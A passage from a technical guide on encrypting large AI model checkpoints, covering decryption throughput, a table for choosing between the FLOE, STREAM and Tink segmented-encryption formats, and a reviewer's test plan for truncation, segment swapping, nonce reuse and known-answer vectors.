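Decryption can become the bottleneck when the encrypted weights are already in memory. *FlashBoot* copies weights from main memory to each GPU at about 185 GB/s, and decrypting that fast would take 18 Genoa cores per GPU. Its background process reads the weights from disk into memory while the inference engine is starting, and it could avoid this bottleneck by decrypting them at the same time. *FlashBoot* can also copy a loaded model from one server's GPUs to another's, so only the first server would have to decrypt it.

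Careless copying can take more time than the cipher. In *fast-floe 0.3.4*, decryption on the Zen 5 chip ran at 22 GiB/s when it overwrote its input, but at only 12 GiB/s when it wrote to a separate buffer. *CryptoTensors* found that saving an encrypted model took about 60% longer than saving a plain one. For one tensor of about 300 MiB, copying the data accounted for 78% of the extra time and encrypting it for only 22%.

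Encryption is about as fast as decryption, so it isn't a bottleneck when saving a checkpoint either. Nebius' *MLPerf® Storage v3.0 results* report that one machine wrote checkpoints to the company's object storage at 2.81 GiB/s, less than a third of the speed at which one Genoa core can encrypt. If 400 workers each encrypt one shard, each shard takes about half a second.

### Choosing a construction

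| Requirement | Choice | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A FIPS-validated module that generates its own nonces | FLOE | The implementation must actually use that module |
| Many workers writing one file | FLOE or STREAM | Each position gets encrypted once, and only one segment has the last-segment flag |
| Partial reads in Java or C++ | Tink | The program checks the last segment itself |
| Partial reads in Rust | FLOE or STREAM | With STREAM, every segment's associated data includes the shard's name |
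| Length unknown at the start | Any of the three | The writer must mark the end |
| Key commitment | FLOE | None |
| None of these | Tink | A 256-bit key type |

The first row follows the reading of the FIPS rules by Fábrega and colleagues.

Only the single 2 TB archive requires parallel writing. With 400 shards, each worker writes its own file from start to finish, which Tink supports.

When the input length is unknown, the writer can hold back each full segment until more data arrive or the input ends, which shows whether that segment is the last. Or it can write the segment as an ordinary one and add an empty last segment if the input then ends. An example in *fast-floe 0.3.4*'s documentation uses the second method.

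For the 400 shards, a developer who doesn't need a validated module could use Tink's `AES256_GCM_HKDF_1MB` with the 40-byte associated data from the previous section. This adds 30.5 MB, or 0.0015%, to the whole checkpoint. A lab that loads weights in Python would still have to write or wrap a seekable reader.

### What to test

A reviewer should begin by decrypting an unaltered file, because a reader that rejects everything would pass most of the other tests.

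| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Decrypt an unaltered file | The original, byte for byte |
| Drop the last segment | An error, never a normal end of file |
| Cut the file after segment 3,000 | The same |
| Add bytes after the last segment | An error when the reader reaches the end |
| Swap segments 5 and 9 | An error at segment 5 |
| Replace segment 5 with segment 5 of another file under the same main key | An error at segment 5 |
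| Change one byte of the associated data | An error before any plaintext comes out |
| Encrypt an empty file | A header and one empty segment, which decrypt to zero bytes |
| Cut a file down to its header, or to nothing | An error, not an empty file |
| Use lengths just below, at and just above a segment boundary | The original, and still an error if the last segment is missing |
| Encrypt a file larger than 64 GiB | The original if segmented; a refusal if the program uses a single AES-GCM call |
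| Kill the encrypter partway through and retry | A new header, and no reuse of a key with the same nonce |
| Exchange two complete shards | An error at the first segment read |
| Restore a complete older checkpoint | Successful decryption, but rejection by the loader |

The reviewer should run the tests on every method the application uses to read the file, and check what the application finally loads, because it might treat an error as the end of the file, as the section on Tink describes.

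A reader that processes the file in order may output segments 0 to 4 before it fails at segment 5. That is correct behaviour, but the application must not load the partial result.

Random-access readers can detect truncation at different times. *fast-floe 0.3.4*'s reader checks the last segment when it opens a file, so it should reject a truncated file immediately. Tink's C++ reader doesn't check it then, so a truncation test also has to read the end of the file.

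**Segment boundaries.** In Tink's 1 MB format with a 256-bit key, two full segments hold 2,097,080 bytes of plaintext. The reviewer should test that length, one byte less and one byte more. A plaintext of exactly 1 MiB would miss the boundary because the header and tags take up some of the space. For FLOE with encrypted segments of 1 MiB, the boundaries are at multiples of 1,048,544 bytes. The truncation tests also need files of these lengths, because the Bouncy Castle bug occurred only when the last chunk was full.

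**Files over 64 GiB.** A file of zeros makes a good test because XORing zeros with the keystream leaves the keystream as the ciphertext. If a program encrypts 65 GiB of zeros in one AES-GCM call without checking the limit, the ciphertext starts to repeat after exactly 64 GiB. In a correctly segmented file, no 16-byte block of ciphertext should repeat. The test also detects segment counters that are too short. With 1 MiB segments, a 2-byte counter returns to zero at segment 65,536, which is the 64 GiB mark. Encrypting the test file takes about 7 seconds on one Genoa core.

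To test retries after a crash, the reviewer can encrypt a known file, kill the process at a random point, restart it, and compare the two outputs segment by segment. If the plaintext was the same both times and any encrypted segment is identical, the program reused a key and nonce. Ordinary use may not reveal the mistake, because both files decrypt correctly.

The reviewer should repeat the retry test after restoring a virtual machine snapshot and, if the software uses a nonce counter, after restoring an old counter file.

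The simplest safe design discards the partial file and starts again with a new header. For a 5 GB shard, that wastes at most half a second of encryption on one Genoa core. Resending the same encrypted bytes after a failed upload is safe because nothing is encrypted again.

A writer can also leave an incomplete file without raising an error. The *fast-floe 0.3.4* documentation warns that a program must call `finish` or `try_finish`, because dropping an unfinished writer truncates the message. The reviewer should omit this call in one test and confirm that the reader rejects the file.

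### Test vectors

Known-answer tests give fixed inputs and the expected output, so a developer can check that two implementations use the same format.

Snowflake publishes test vectors for FLOE in the `kats/` folder of its specification. The tests in *floe-rs 0.1.0* (Jelić, 2026) use vectors with segments of 64 bytes, 4 KiB and 1 MiB, and a separate test covers an empty plaintext. Segments of 64 bytes also make it possible to test a change of segment key with a small file. Each holds 32 bytes of plaintext, so a 34 MB file has more than 2^20 segments, which is enough if the key changes every 2^20 segments.

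C2SP hosts Wycheproof and CCTV, two general collections of cryptographic tests. Wycheproof tests libraries against known attacks and is a good way to check the AES-GCM implementation underneath a file format. CCTV provides reusable test vectors.

STREAM doesn't specify a nonce layout, so test vectors for one STREAM library may not work with another. A developer writing a separate reader for Tink files can test it on files generated with the official library.

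Known-answer tests can't replace the tampering tests above, as the Bouncy Castle bug showed.
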